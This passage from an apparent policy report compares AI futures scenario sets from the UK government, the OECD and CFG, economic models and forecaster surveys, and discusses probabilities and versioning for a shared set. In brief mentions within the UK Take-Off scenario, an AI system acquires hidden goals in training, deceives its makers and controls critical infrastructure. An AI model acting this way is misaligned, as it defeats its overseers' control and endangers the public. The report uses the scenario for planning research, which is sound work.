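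Every scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of six drivers. The ends of the scale are the most extreme outcomes the office considers plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond the systems of mid-2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
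| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier and that their systems are affordable. A high score for security means that AI behaves as intended and misuse is limited.

The capability scores correspond to three trajectories. In the lowest, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. It writes nearly all code and can do the work of a competent assistant, but it struggles with open-ended tasks. In Slow Burn, legal and social obstacles limit the use of AI, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, open-weight models almost catch up with the best proprietary ones, and both businesses and criminals can adapt them cheaply.

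In the middle trajectory, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks and can finish projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. In Augmented Growth, the most hopeful scenario, firms keep people involved in most tasks, new jobs appear and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms use equally capable AI to replace their staff. Unemployment rises to recession levels, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad.

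Take-Off is the only scenario in the highest trajectory, in which AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. The economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom, while unemployment exceeds recession levels. The leading AI system acquired hidden goals during training and now controls critical infrastructure.

The selection method dates from 2023, when the office used five drivers. It took two extremes for each driver, which gave 32 combinations, and removed the incoherent ones by comparing every outcome with every other. Experts then voted on a shortlist of 13 and chose the five they found most varied and informative. More than 70 experts took part in that exercise. For the 2026 edition, the office made labour displacement a separate driver and rewrote every narrative. It held workshops with officials from 13 government bodies and consulted 16 outside experts, including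 Korinek and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

The scenarios focus on 2030, and each includes a short outlook to 2040. Just as the SSPs leave out new climate policy, these scenarios leave out any new action by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and see how it would perform.

For research, the most useful feature is that two pairs of scenarios share a capability trajectory. An economist could compare Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy and rule out AI's abilities as the cause of any difference in outcomes. But all five of the other drivers also change between them. If wages fall in one and rise in the other, she can't tell whether the cause is market concentration, faster adoption or the collapse of cooperation between countries.

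She would have a second problem, because labour displacement is one of the inputs. She can't study what AI does to employment using scenarios that already assume the answer. CFG avoided this by classing job losses as a consequence. The UK's choice is reasonable for government planners, since a benefits office needs to know how it would cope with mass unemployment whatever the cause.

The Government Office for Science also acknowledges that its scenarios generally link higher capability to higher adoption, although laws, habits or costs could slow the spread of even very capable AI. The IMF exercise described earlier used highly capable AI that spreads slowly as its baseline, so a team at the IMF would find no UK scenario that matches it.

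### The OECD's four trajectories

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) took a narrower approach in their OECD working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They cover what AI can do and say little about who controls it, who uses it or what happens to jobs. They describe four paths to 2030: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates.

They describe each path with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales still in a trial version. Each scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical and show the highest level AI might reach.

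| Indicator | Late 2024, and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
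| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Metacognition here means a system's ability to check its own reasoning and to know what it doesn't know. Robotic intelligence is the ability to act independently in the physical world.

Nine scales with five levels each allow nearly two million profiles. Hobbs and colleagues reduced these to four by assuming that abilities keep improving at about their present rates relative to one another, so that only the overall pace varies. They then relaxed the assumption in eight variants, two for each of the four. In "Digital-Only AI", for example, systems do professional work on a computer but remain clumsy in the physical world. In "Forgetful AI", they are creative and self-critical but learn little after release. The last two variants are AGI and superintelligence.

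The path AI takes depends mostly on technical factors, including whether larger training runs keep producing better models, whether skills learned in mathematics and coding carry over to other work, and how much AI speeds up its own development. Computing power, data, energy and investment also matter. For each path, Hobbs and colleagues give evidence for and against it and a historical comparison. They compare a stall in AI progress to the history of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose steadily from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

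Nine specialists in computer science and robotics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, were interviewed, and an OECD expert group reviewed the draft. The specialists mostly expected AI in 2030 to match the Progress Slows or Progress Continues scenario, but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible.

Policy appears only as one possible cause of faster or slower progress. Progress might stall because governments restrict AI, investors lose interest or the technology reaches a limit, and the capability scores are the same in each case. Users can supply the reason and the society in which it happens.

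### How the three sets line up

The sets have no common scale, so the matches below rest on how each describes AI's abilities around 2030.

| What AI can do | OECD | UK | CFG | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as in 2025 | Progress Stalls | None | Plateau, with the ending "A bright winter" | The UK's lowest trajectory is well above this level |
| Assist with well-defined tasks lasting hours or days | Progress Slows | Slow Burn, Open Frontier | Plateau, with the ending "Decentralised mayhem"; Big AI | A few companies dominate in Big AI, while many compete in Open Frontier |
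| Complete month-long professional projects | Progress Continues | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy | Diplomacy | AI in Diplomacy goes well beyond this level after 2030 |
| Match or surpass experts at nearly all cognitive work | Progress Accelerates | Take-Off | Arms race, Take-off | CFG has two scenarios for what the UK combines in one |

The OECD and UK sets agree closely on capability, except that the UK set has no equivalent of the OECD's stall scenario. The three UK trajectories correspond to the OECD's upper three, and some of the wording is almost the same. For instance, robots in the fastest path of each set can handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments".

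This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the projects involved some of the same people. Hamish Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also advised on the UK scenarios and contributed to CFG's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence advised both the UK and CFG. The AI Security Institute helped write the UK set, and one of its staff was among the OECD's nine interviewees. CFG also belonged to the AI Scenarios Network, an informal group whose members criticised one another's drafts. A common set based on what the three have in common would therefore reflect the views of a fairly small group.

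Whether to include a stall scenario depends partly on the date. The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario assumes that in 2030 AI will complete software tasks of about four hours at least half the time. By February 2026, when the OECD paper appeared, the leading models could already complete tasks of about 12 hours, according to the Government Office for Science. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the OECD's scenario assumes.

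The sets describe some similar social developments. A bright winter and Slow Burn both feature a collapse in AI investment, cautious adoption and adequate defences against misuse. In Decentralised mayhem and Open Frontier, powerful downloadable models help criminals more than defenders. In Diplomacy and Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents frighten governments into agreeing on safety standards.

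Transformation Economy is harder to place. Its AI is about as capable as the AI in the early years of Diplomacy, but its politics are closer to Big AI, in which European countries depend on a few American companies. Matching the scenarios by market structure would therefore produce a different table from matching them by capability. CFG's war over Taiwan has no full counterpart in either official set, although the UK mentions conflict in East Asia in Open Frontier and the risk of escalation in Take-Off.

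### Capability and society, together or apart

A common set could describe capability alone, as the OECD's does, or combine it with social and political conditions, as the UK's and CFG's do. It could also keep the two separate, as the climate grid does, with capability trajectories on one axis and kinds of society on the other. Four trajectories and three kinds of society would make 12 combinations, and a researcher could hold either one constant. None of the three sets works this way, but the UK report describes its capability trajectories separately in an annex, for people who want to use them alone.

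The main argument for separation is that different causes can produce the same trajectory. In Slow Burn, progress slows because computing power and data run short and current designs reach their limits. In Open Frontier, it slows because a conflict disrupts the supply of chips. A study of how AI assistants affect accountants could use the same capability description for both scenarios, but a study of trade would also need to account for the conflict.

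However, AI and society may influence each other too quickly to be treated separately. In Take-Off, rivalry between countries leads developers to neglect safety, and the resulting AI increases the rivalry within a few years. The social half of the grid would have to leave out AI's effects on society, as the SSPs leave out climate damage, and describe only background conditions, such as trust in institutions or relations between the major powers. Researchers would then study labour displacement instead of assuming it.

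Adoption doesn't fit well in either half because it depends on what AI can do, but also on law, cost and habit. The IMF's work suggests that economists want to vary it independently. Adding three speeds of adoption to the grid would turn 12 combinations into 36. The maintainer would then need to recommend a handful, much as the IPCC concentrated on five cells of the climate grid.

The set could solve part of the problem without a grid by keeping complete narratives like the UK's but including at least one pair that differs in a single driver. For example, an economist could measure the effect of adoption directly by comparing two versions of Augmented Growth, one with fast adoption and one with slow.

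Separate capability trajectories would also need to be ranked. Climate researchers can rank the RCPs by radiative forcing, but AI has no single agreed measure for this. The OECD's indicators sometimes conflict. The systems in Forgetful AI score higher than those in Progress Slows on creativity, metacognition, vision and both physical scales, but lower on social interaction, so neither group is simply more capable. The computing power used in training is a single number, but CFG warns that it doesn't track capability directly, because better methods can achieve more with the same amount.

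### What to do about policy

The UK's approach to policy works because its users all belong to one government. Users of an international set would want to test the decisions of many governments, and one government may control what another has to take as given. Convergence Analysis makes this point about drivers in general. For example, a small country has to accept American export controls on chips, while an official in Washington may want to know what would happen without them.

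The UK scenarios already contain a good deal of other countries' policy. In Take-Off, the US has merged its leading companies into a partnership with the government, and China has nationalised its AI sector. An American researcher testing nationalisation would therefore find part of the policy already in the baseline. The scenarios don't fully exclude British policy either, because Augmented Growth depends on safety standards agreed by allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs.

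In CFG's stories, policy is fully part of the scenario. In Diplomacy, an accident leads to a summit, a pause and finally a treaty. This helps readers understand how an agreement might come about, but it is much less helpful for measuring what the agreement achieves, because there is no version of the same world without the agreement.

One solution would be to fix all policy, including laws and export controls, as it stood on a stated date in every scenario and let users add new measures. This would be clear and fair to all countries, but it would make the faster scenarios hard to believe. The Government Office for Science assumes that neither a public backlash nor a major redistribution of income stops AI from replacing workers, which is a strong assumption for a country where millions have lost their jobs.

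Alternatively, an AI set could keep new policies separate from its scenarios, as climate modellers do, and offer two or three standard policy packages, such as international licensing of the most powerful models or large payments to displaced workers. Teams that tested the same package could then compare their results.

### Sectors and regions

A small set of scenarios can't contain every detail that researchers in health, energy or defence need. The UK office keeps its set broad and encourages departments to write their own extensions.

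The Department of Health and Social Care has done so. It assumed high capability because it wanted to examine how the health system would use advanced AI, and so kept only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. It redefined other drivers for healthcare. Access, for example, came to mean the infrastructure needed to run AI across the health service. The workforce became an effect to examine, along with patients' experience and fairness. Clinicians, regulators and other experts then commented on the results in interviews.

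The example suggests that extensions are practical but can make studies harder to compare. The department dropped both scenarios with slower progress and extended the other three further into the future. If another department kept Slow Burn and dropped Take-Off, only two scenarios would appear in both studies. The maintainer of a common set could ask every team to include at least two named core scenarios and state any changes to them. Teams could add any details about hospitals or power stations that didn't contradict the core scenarios.

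Some of the present narratives describe the world from one country's perspective, which makes them harder to extend to other regions. In Transformation Economy, profits flow overseas and UK growth suffers, but the US would receive those profits. The shared text would have to describe the global pattern, such as two US companies with nearly the whole market, and leave the consequences for each country to people who study that country. The OECD's paths wouldn't need this editing because they contain so little about society, but a regional team would have to supply almost all of that material.

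### Extreme outcomes

All three sets include AI that surpasses people at most cognitive work, but they treat catastrophe differently. Two of CFG's stories go as far as war and loss of control. The UK set stops earlier; in its Take-Off scenario, a deceptive AI system controls critical infrastructure by 2030, but the possibility that it causes devastating harm appears only in the outlook to 2040. The OECD paper includes superintelligence as a variant but doesn't discuss its effects on the world.

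An economist can't do much with a scenario that ends in human extinction, and even a major war would obscure most of the effects she wants to measure. But if the set left out extreme outcomes, researchers who study them would have to keep writing their own scenarios, and everyone else might come to assume that the remaining ones cover the full range of possibilities. CFG's branching structure could serve both groups. The core scenario could stop while disaster is possible but hasn't happened, and optional endings could continue from there. Research on wages and on catastrophe would then use the same scenario for the years before the branch.

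The set also needs a less dangerous version of its fastest scenario. The UK set has only one future in which AI outperforms experts at nearly everything, and that future also includes an arms race and AI that deceives its makers. CFG gets closer to a safe version in the treaty ending of Diplomacy, where researchers solve the main technical problems before the most advanced systems spread, but that world depends on an elaborate licensing regime. If Take-Off were the common set's only scenario with very rapid progress, every team studying highly capable AI would also have to assume that nobody controls it.

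## Whether the scenarios should carry numbers and probabilities

A phrase such as "AI can do most office work" is enough to start a discussion, but an economist who wants to model it has to decide what share of tasks it means, and in which year. If a shared set doesn't supply that figure, each team will choose its own and the results will again be hard to compare. It is less obvious that giving each scenario an unemployment rate or a probability, such as 10 percent, would help. Nobody has yet proposed which numbers a shared AI set should carry, so the evidence comes from separate studies of AI and from climate research.

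People may call a scenario "quantified" when it has any of four kinds of number:

- Numerical inputs describe the assumed future, such as the share of tasks AI can do each year.
- Modelled outputs are what a particular model calculates from the inputs, such as growth, wages and unemployment.
- Conditional forecasts are people's estimates of such results, on the assumption that the scenario occurs.
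- Scenario probabilities are estimates of how likely each scenario is.

A set of scenarios can include some kinds of numbers without others. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), used in climate research, came with model inputs such as population, but no probabilities. The UK and OECD scenarios score AI's capabilities from 1 to 5. These scores describe levels of ability, but economic models can't use them in calculations.

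### From AI's abilities to unemployment

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts a number on almost everything. The paper, which the company-funded Anthropic Institute published in September, sets out the Anthropic model mentioned earlier and covers the US economy from 2026 to 2030. Korinek's 2023 scenarios differed only in when AGI arrives. The new ones replace that date with quantities that statisticians could in principle measure.

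| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 that AI automates | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's old group of occupations, compared with inside it | 17% | 8% | 4% |
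| Share of their staff shortage that growing occupations advertise each month | 10% | 25% | 50% |

The calculation begins with the first two rows. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks and people use it for 40 percent of that work, so AI plays a part in 12 percent of the economy's work. The estimate for mid-2026, from which all three scenarios start, is 1.4 percent. The gain in total factor productivity is then roughly

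gain ≈ s × m × d × a

where s is workers' share of national income before AI (0.6), m is the share of tasks AI affects, d is the share of that work for which people use it, and a is the productivity gain, expressed as a logarithm. For the substantial scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.032, or 3.2 percent. The full model, which also allows for slightly faster research, gives 3.1 percent.

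GDP rises by more than this because AI makes capital such as data centres more profitable, so firms build more of it. In the substantial scenario, the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, and GDP is 8.3 percent larger.

Automation also moves income from workers to the owners of capital. Employers need fewer people in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. Pay in these jobs moves only about halfway to its new level in a year, so employers lay people off as well. Those people mostly have to find work in other fields, where a former software engineer is much less likely to be hired than an experienced electrician. Unemployment rises when cognitive occupations shed workers faster than the rest of the economy hires them.

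| Result at the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of national income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
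| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, because the economy is a third larger but their share of it is a quarter smaller. Nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. A transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would restore cognitive workers' income to its level without AI.

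A shared set could adopt inputs of this kind with little change. The outputs are harder to share because they depend heavily on assumptions that have little to do with AI, such as how strongly investors respond when the return on capital rises. Under the main assumption, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.7 percent higher than without AI. If investors respond only a third as strongly, it is 9.2 percent lower.

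The speed at which pay adjusts matters just as much. If cognitive workers' pay adjusts at once, it is 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed. If pay takes seven years to adjust halfway, it is 2.8 percent higher than without AI, and 24 percent of them are unemployed. Listing 17.9 percent unemployment as part of the scenario would commit every user to one team's view of the labour market. The set could still publish the figure as one model's result, beside other models' results for the same inputs.

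A common set of scenarios should also let users vary AI's progress and its effect on jobs separately, because two futures with similar growth can be very different for workers. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, AI becomes more capable, spreads further and becomes harder on workers all at once. Korinek and colleagues also tried a mixture, in which AI advances as in the substantial scenario but displaces workers as in the extreme one, and investors respond weakly. GDP was 7.2 percent higher than without AI, not far from the substantial scenario's 8.3 percent, but workers' total income fell by an amount equal to 4.3 percent of GDP, whereas in the substantial scenario it rose slightly.

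A survey of 10,980 US adults, carried out for the same paper in August 2026, gives another reason to share inputs rather than outputs, because different assumptions can lead to almost the same GDP. Korinek and colleagues converted people's expectations into the model's inputs and ran the model for each of the 3,259 respondents who had answered every question. The median result was a GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. But respondents typically expected AI to affect 44 percent of tasks, compared with 30 percent in that scenario, and to replace the worker in only about half of its uses, compared with three quarters.

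### A public model and a common scenario

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from the research group Epoch AI, comes closest to offering shared numbers. It is an integrated assessment model, the type that climate researchers use to turn the SSPs into emissions. In the model, investment pays for computing power and better algorithms, which allow AI to automate more tasks. Automation raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested.

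Epoch AI offered the GATE model to researchers and policymakers as an online tool, invited them to collaborate on it and planned regular updates. The offer didn't include a fixed set of scenarios. According to Epoch AI, GATE has more than forty parameters, so two teams could both use it and study completely different futures. To share a scenario, they would have to agree on every setting and publish the settings under a name.

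GATE's default settings can't fill this role. Under them, the world immediately spends a fifth of its output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on developing AI, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. The default for the amount of computing needed to train AI that can do every task is 10^36.5 operations, but Epoch AI considers anything from 10^33 to 10^41 possible, a 100-million-fold range. It regards GATE as more useful for understanding how investment and automation reinforce each other than for exact figures, and says the results aren't its own forecasts.

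Common inputs are also hard to choose because one model may calculate what another assumes. Korinek and colleagues assume the share of the economy's work that AI can affect, while GATE calculates it from investment. If a shared set of scenarios fixed this share for each year, GATE's users would have to enter it directly into the part of the model that calculates output. This looks feasible because GATE consists of three separate modules, but economic growth could then no longer speed up AI in the model. The SSPs omit a similar feedback by leaving climate damage out of their income figures.

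GATE has an optional setting for what investors believe, which most AI scenarios omit. In an example from the documentation, investors initially think there is a 50 percent chance that AI can never automate more than half of all tasks. They invest cautiously and growth is slower, even though full automation turns out to be possible. A scenario may therefore need to state what people in it expect, whether or not anyone gives a probability for the scenario itself.

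### What people expect in each scenario

Conditional forecasts come from surveys such as the one by Karger and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it with economists from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities from October 2025 to February 2026.

Their descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress covered far more than software. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate one, robotic taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI completes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

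The table gives each group's median forecasts for 2050, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid AI progress by 2030. The "AI experts" are 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is now about 62 percent.

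| Group | People | Annual growth, overall | Annual growth, rapid progress | Participation, overall | Participation, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 52 | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 401 | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

With rapid progress, the economists also expected the richest tenth of US households to own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, a level last seen in 1939. They were very uncertain about all of this. The typical economist gave an 80 percent chance that growth in that scenario would be between 1 and 7 percent a year. They most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason such capable AI would not raise growth further. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars.

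These forecasts are well below what Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario might suggest. The survey used average growth over the five years before 2030, and on that measure their model's three scenarios come to about 2.3, 3.7 and 7.9 percent a year. The economists' median forecast for rapid progress was 3.3 percent, below the 3.7 percent in the model's substantial scenario, although AI in the survey's rapid scenario surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

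Low expectations about AI use can't be the whole explanation. Assuming rapid progress, the economists expected people to use generative AI in 24 percent of their working hours by 2030. Hours and tasks are different measures, but this falls between the 12 percent of work that involves AI in the substantial scenario and the 30 percent in the extreme one. The economists probably expect less benefit from each use, or more trouble elsewhere in the economy. Researchers could investigate this properly if the survey and the model used the same scenarios.

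The survey has some limits as a guide to expert opinion. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts, but only 147 finished the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but correcting for experience and region changed the results little.

A conditional forecast also differs from an estimate of AI's effect, because an economist who imagines rapid progress may also imagine lighter regulation or a more unstable world and include the consequences in the forecast. Karger and colleagues point out that worlds with rapid and slow progress probably differ in more than AI. Describing the scenario more fully would leave respondents less to assume, and asking about specific policies can also help. The economists predicted that with rapid progress, a retraining programme would add 0.2 percentage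 points to growth in 2030, while a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would reduce labour force participation by two points.

It would make sense to publish such forecasts alongside a common set of scenarios, as with model outputs, rather than in the scenarios themselves. The groups disagree too much for one answer to represent them all. Most of the forecasts will also never be tested, because by 2030 people will be able to check only those for whichever of the three scenarios comes closest to what happened.

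### What a scenario's probability would mean

A detailed scenario has almost no chance of coming true in every detail, so anyone who gives it a probability has to say what would count as a match. Karger and colleagues asked how likely it was that a panel of experts would judge each of their three scenarios the best overall match for AI in 2030. On average, the economists gave slow progress 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. The superforecasters gave rapid progress 12.6 percent, and the public gave it 18.1 percent.

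Probabilities of this kind depend on which other scenarios are available. If the survey had included a fourth scenario between moderate and rapid, some futures that now count as rapid would have matched it better, and the probability of rapid progress would have fallen even though nobody had changed their mind about AI. A threshold avoids this problem, because the chance that AI can do at least half of all office tasks by 2030 doesn't depend on how many scenarios there are. But a threshold leaves out everything else in the narrative.

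Either kind of probability would help people choose between risks. For example, a government might be able to spend £1 billion on preparations that would save £20 billion if AI progress were rapid and nothing otherwise. The spending would be worthwhile if rapid progress had more than a 5 percent chance. At least three quarters of the economists put it at 6.7 percent or more, so most of them could support the plan despite their disagreement. If the preparations would save only £8 billion, the chance would have to exceed 12.5 percent, and the economists would be divided. Without any probabilities, officials couldn't tell these cases apart.

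If the scenarios carry no probabilities, readers may also supply their own. They may assume that three scenarios are equally likely, or that the middle one is the official expectation. The people who choose the scenarios still have to make some judgement about likelihood if they require each one to be plausible, as climate modellers do.

The first argument against including probabilities is that experts disagree about them. A quarter of the AI experts gave slow progress a probability of 16.5 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 60 percent or more. An average of these answers would look more exact and more widely accepted than it is, especially in an official set of scenarios beside carefully measured inputs.

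A deeper problem is that the chance of mass unemployment depends partly on what governments do, and governments would be among the set's main readers. If forecasters thought mass unemployment unlikely because they expected a strong response, officials might take comfort from the low figure and do less. If the scenarios leave out all new policies so that users can test policies against them, the scenarios' literal probability is close to zero, since some government will almost certainly act.

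### The dispute over RCP8.5

Climate researchers have already debated whether scenarios should carry probabilities. RCP8.5, the highest of the four original concentration pathways, had no assigned probability and became one of the most heavily used scenarios in the field. Researchers then argued about whether it was plausible. The IPCC's latest assessment described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, given recent developments in the energy sector.

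*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) traces part of the confusion to how the pathway began. In 2007, its developers chose it to represent the top tenth of the scenarios then available, ranked by radiative forcing. Modellers hadn't designed those scenarios to be equally likely, so the share that reached a given level showed only what they had chosen to study. Readers can easily mistake that top tenth for a 10 percent chance.

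To estimate the actual probability, Sarofim and colleagues took 10,000 projections of emissions, which drew on experts' judgements about population, economic growth and emissions per unit of output. They ran each through 1,001 versions of a simple climate model, about ten million combinations in all. The median forcing in 2100 was 5.1 watts per square metre. The probability of exceeding the highest scenario depended on the measure and the year they used.

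| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 are higher than in SSP5-8.5 | 0.03% |
| Forcing exceeds 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100 | 0.53% |
| Forcing exceeds 8.5 watts per square metre in 2150 | 6.9% |
| Forcing exceeds 8.5 watts per square metre in 2300 | 20% |

The first two rows differ because forcing can be high with lower emissions than in SSP5-8.5 if land and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide or warming releases more methane. Much of the criticism of RCP8.5 concerned its emissions, while climate modellers mainly used it as a path of concentrations. People who disagreed about how likely "8.5" was could therefore have been judging different events.

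This history supports part of the case for probabilities. A clear statement that the pathway had less than a 1 percent chance of being exceeded by 2100 would have made it harder to mistake for a forecast. But that estimate comes from a 2024 study and was not available in 2007. The most readily available figure then was the misleading 10 percent, about 20 times the later estimate. If the developers had printed the 10 percent figure in the scenario's description, it might have stayed in use long after the energy sector had changed.

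An unlikely scenario can also be worth studying. Sarofim and colleagues suggest 1 percent as the lowest probability that matters for general policy analysis, though they accept that others might choose differently. Forcing of 8.5 in 2100 falls below that line, but they still recommend using it for some purposes. A model run with strong warming covers a wide range of temperatures, so researchers can use it to work out the damage at each degree, and the effects stand out more clearly from natural variation. It can also stand in for the climate of the 22nd century, since most runs end in 2100, and it helps governments prepare for improbable but very harmful events.

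AI researchers could use an extreme scenario even if it is unlikely. An economist could test a model on a future in which AI automates half of cognitive work by 2030, to find out where the model's results stop making sense. The scenario might also be a rough guide to 2040 if progress is slower, though it would be a better guide to some results than to others. The total output of a highly automated economy may be much the same whether it took four years or fourteen to get there, but unemployment would be lower after the slower transition because people would have had more time to change jobs.

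They could also repeat the mistake about the top tenth. Korinek and colleagues chose their scenarios to span the published predictions. The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's estimate, the substantial one to forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023, and the extreme one to studies of AGI, including Korinek's earlier scenarios and GATE. They write that "we attach no probabilities to them". A reader could still assume that the substantial scenario is the most likely because it is in the middle, although its position reflects only which predictions have been published.

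### Separate estimates with dates

A shared set could leave out probabilities, as Korinek and colleagues do, while forecasters publish their own estimates separately. Each estimate would include its date, who made it and the event it refers to. Groups could publish different estimates without agreeing on an official one, and revise them without changing the scenarios.

There is some evidence that the scenarios and their probabilities should be able to change separately. Karger and colleagues compared their results with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts who answer repeated surveys. In February 2026, the panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than people in the main survey had given it since October, but its forecasts of the economic results differed little. This fits a pattern in which views about the speed of AI change faster than views about its effects, though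 the two samples contained different people, so it doesn't prove that opinions had changed. If the probabilities were part of the scenarios, every such change would make the set look out of date.

Under this arrangement, users may never see the estimates. RCP8.5 had been in use for many years when Sarofim and colleagues published theirs. A separate paper does little to help a reader who finds a scenario in a government report with no warning attached. Linking to current estimates, including those that conflict, from the same page as the scenarios could reduce this risk. The page could also state what each scenario is for. Describing one as "a test of how well institutions would cope with very fast progress" makes clear that it shouldn't be treated as the expected future, and the description remains true if the odds change.

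Forecasters would also need scenarios precise enough to judge whether they had occurred. Karger and colleagues' rule about cost and reliability removed one source of argument, but even a numerical input can be ambiguous. Korinek and colleagues estimate the share of tasks that AI affects today mainly from how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI system, and give half weight to uses in which it only assists. Another method could give a different share for the same economy. The set would have to specify how each number is measured, or forecasters who agreed about the future could still disagree about whether a scenario had occurred.

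Forecasters need to treat policy separately. They can estimate the chance that AI reaches a scenario's level of capability by a given date, taking into account what governments may do before then. They can also estimate the chance of mass unemployment at that level if governments did nothing new. Multiplying the two figures would not give the overall probability of mass unemployment, because governments would probably act once AI had become that capable.

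## How versions would work

Readers can compare studies done years apart only if the studies used the same scenarios, but scenarios may stop being worth studying soon after a big advance in AI. The usual way to manage this conflict is to publish the set in versions, which are dated, numbered releases that never change after publication. To alter something, the maintainer (the organisation that looks after the set) publishes a new version.

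Nobody appears to have proposed rules for versioning a shared set of AI scenarios. The most useful precedents are a set of climate scenarios for central banks, which has had five main releases and one serious failure, and the UK government's AI scenarios, now in their second edition.

Without versions, readers could miss a change to a scenario. Suppose a web page describes a scenario in which AI can do half of all office tasks by 2030. An economist uses it in March. In June the maintainer changes "half" to "two thirds" without telling anyone, and in September a second economist uses the same page. Both cite the same title and address, so a reader will attribute the difference between their results to their methods.

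The maintainer could instead publish a new set under a new title. Readers would know that the economists had used different scenarios, but not why the figure rose. AI might have improved, someone might have corrected a mistake, or the definition of "office tasks" might have changed. Each new version therefore needs a version number and an explanation of what changed.

### An illustrative scheme

The scheme below is only an illustration, based loosely on how programmers number software.

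- Version 1.0 is the first release.
- Version 1.1 corrects data, such as a figure in the wrong unit, and keeps the narratives and drivers.
- Version 2.0 changes the narratives or drivers, for example by adding a scenario.

Each release comes with a list of changes that gives the old text or figure, the new one and the reason. An archive keeps every version in full, under its own permanent identifier. A study cites the version and the scenario, such as "version 1.1, rapid progress", and describes anything its authors altered.

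The maintainer also sets a date for retiring version 1.1, perhaps a year after version 2.0 comes out. Until then, teams can finish work they began with version 1.1. After that, new studies should use version 2.0, but version 1.1 stays in the archive because readers of older studies still need it.

A list of changes can't show how much a new version alters results, so a few teams have to run the same model on both versions, preferably while they still have the old inputs set up. The results might look like this.

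| Effect of rapid AI progress on wages (invented) | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −4% | −7% | −3 |
| Model B | −2% | −5% | −3 |
| Model C | −6% | −8% | −2 |

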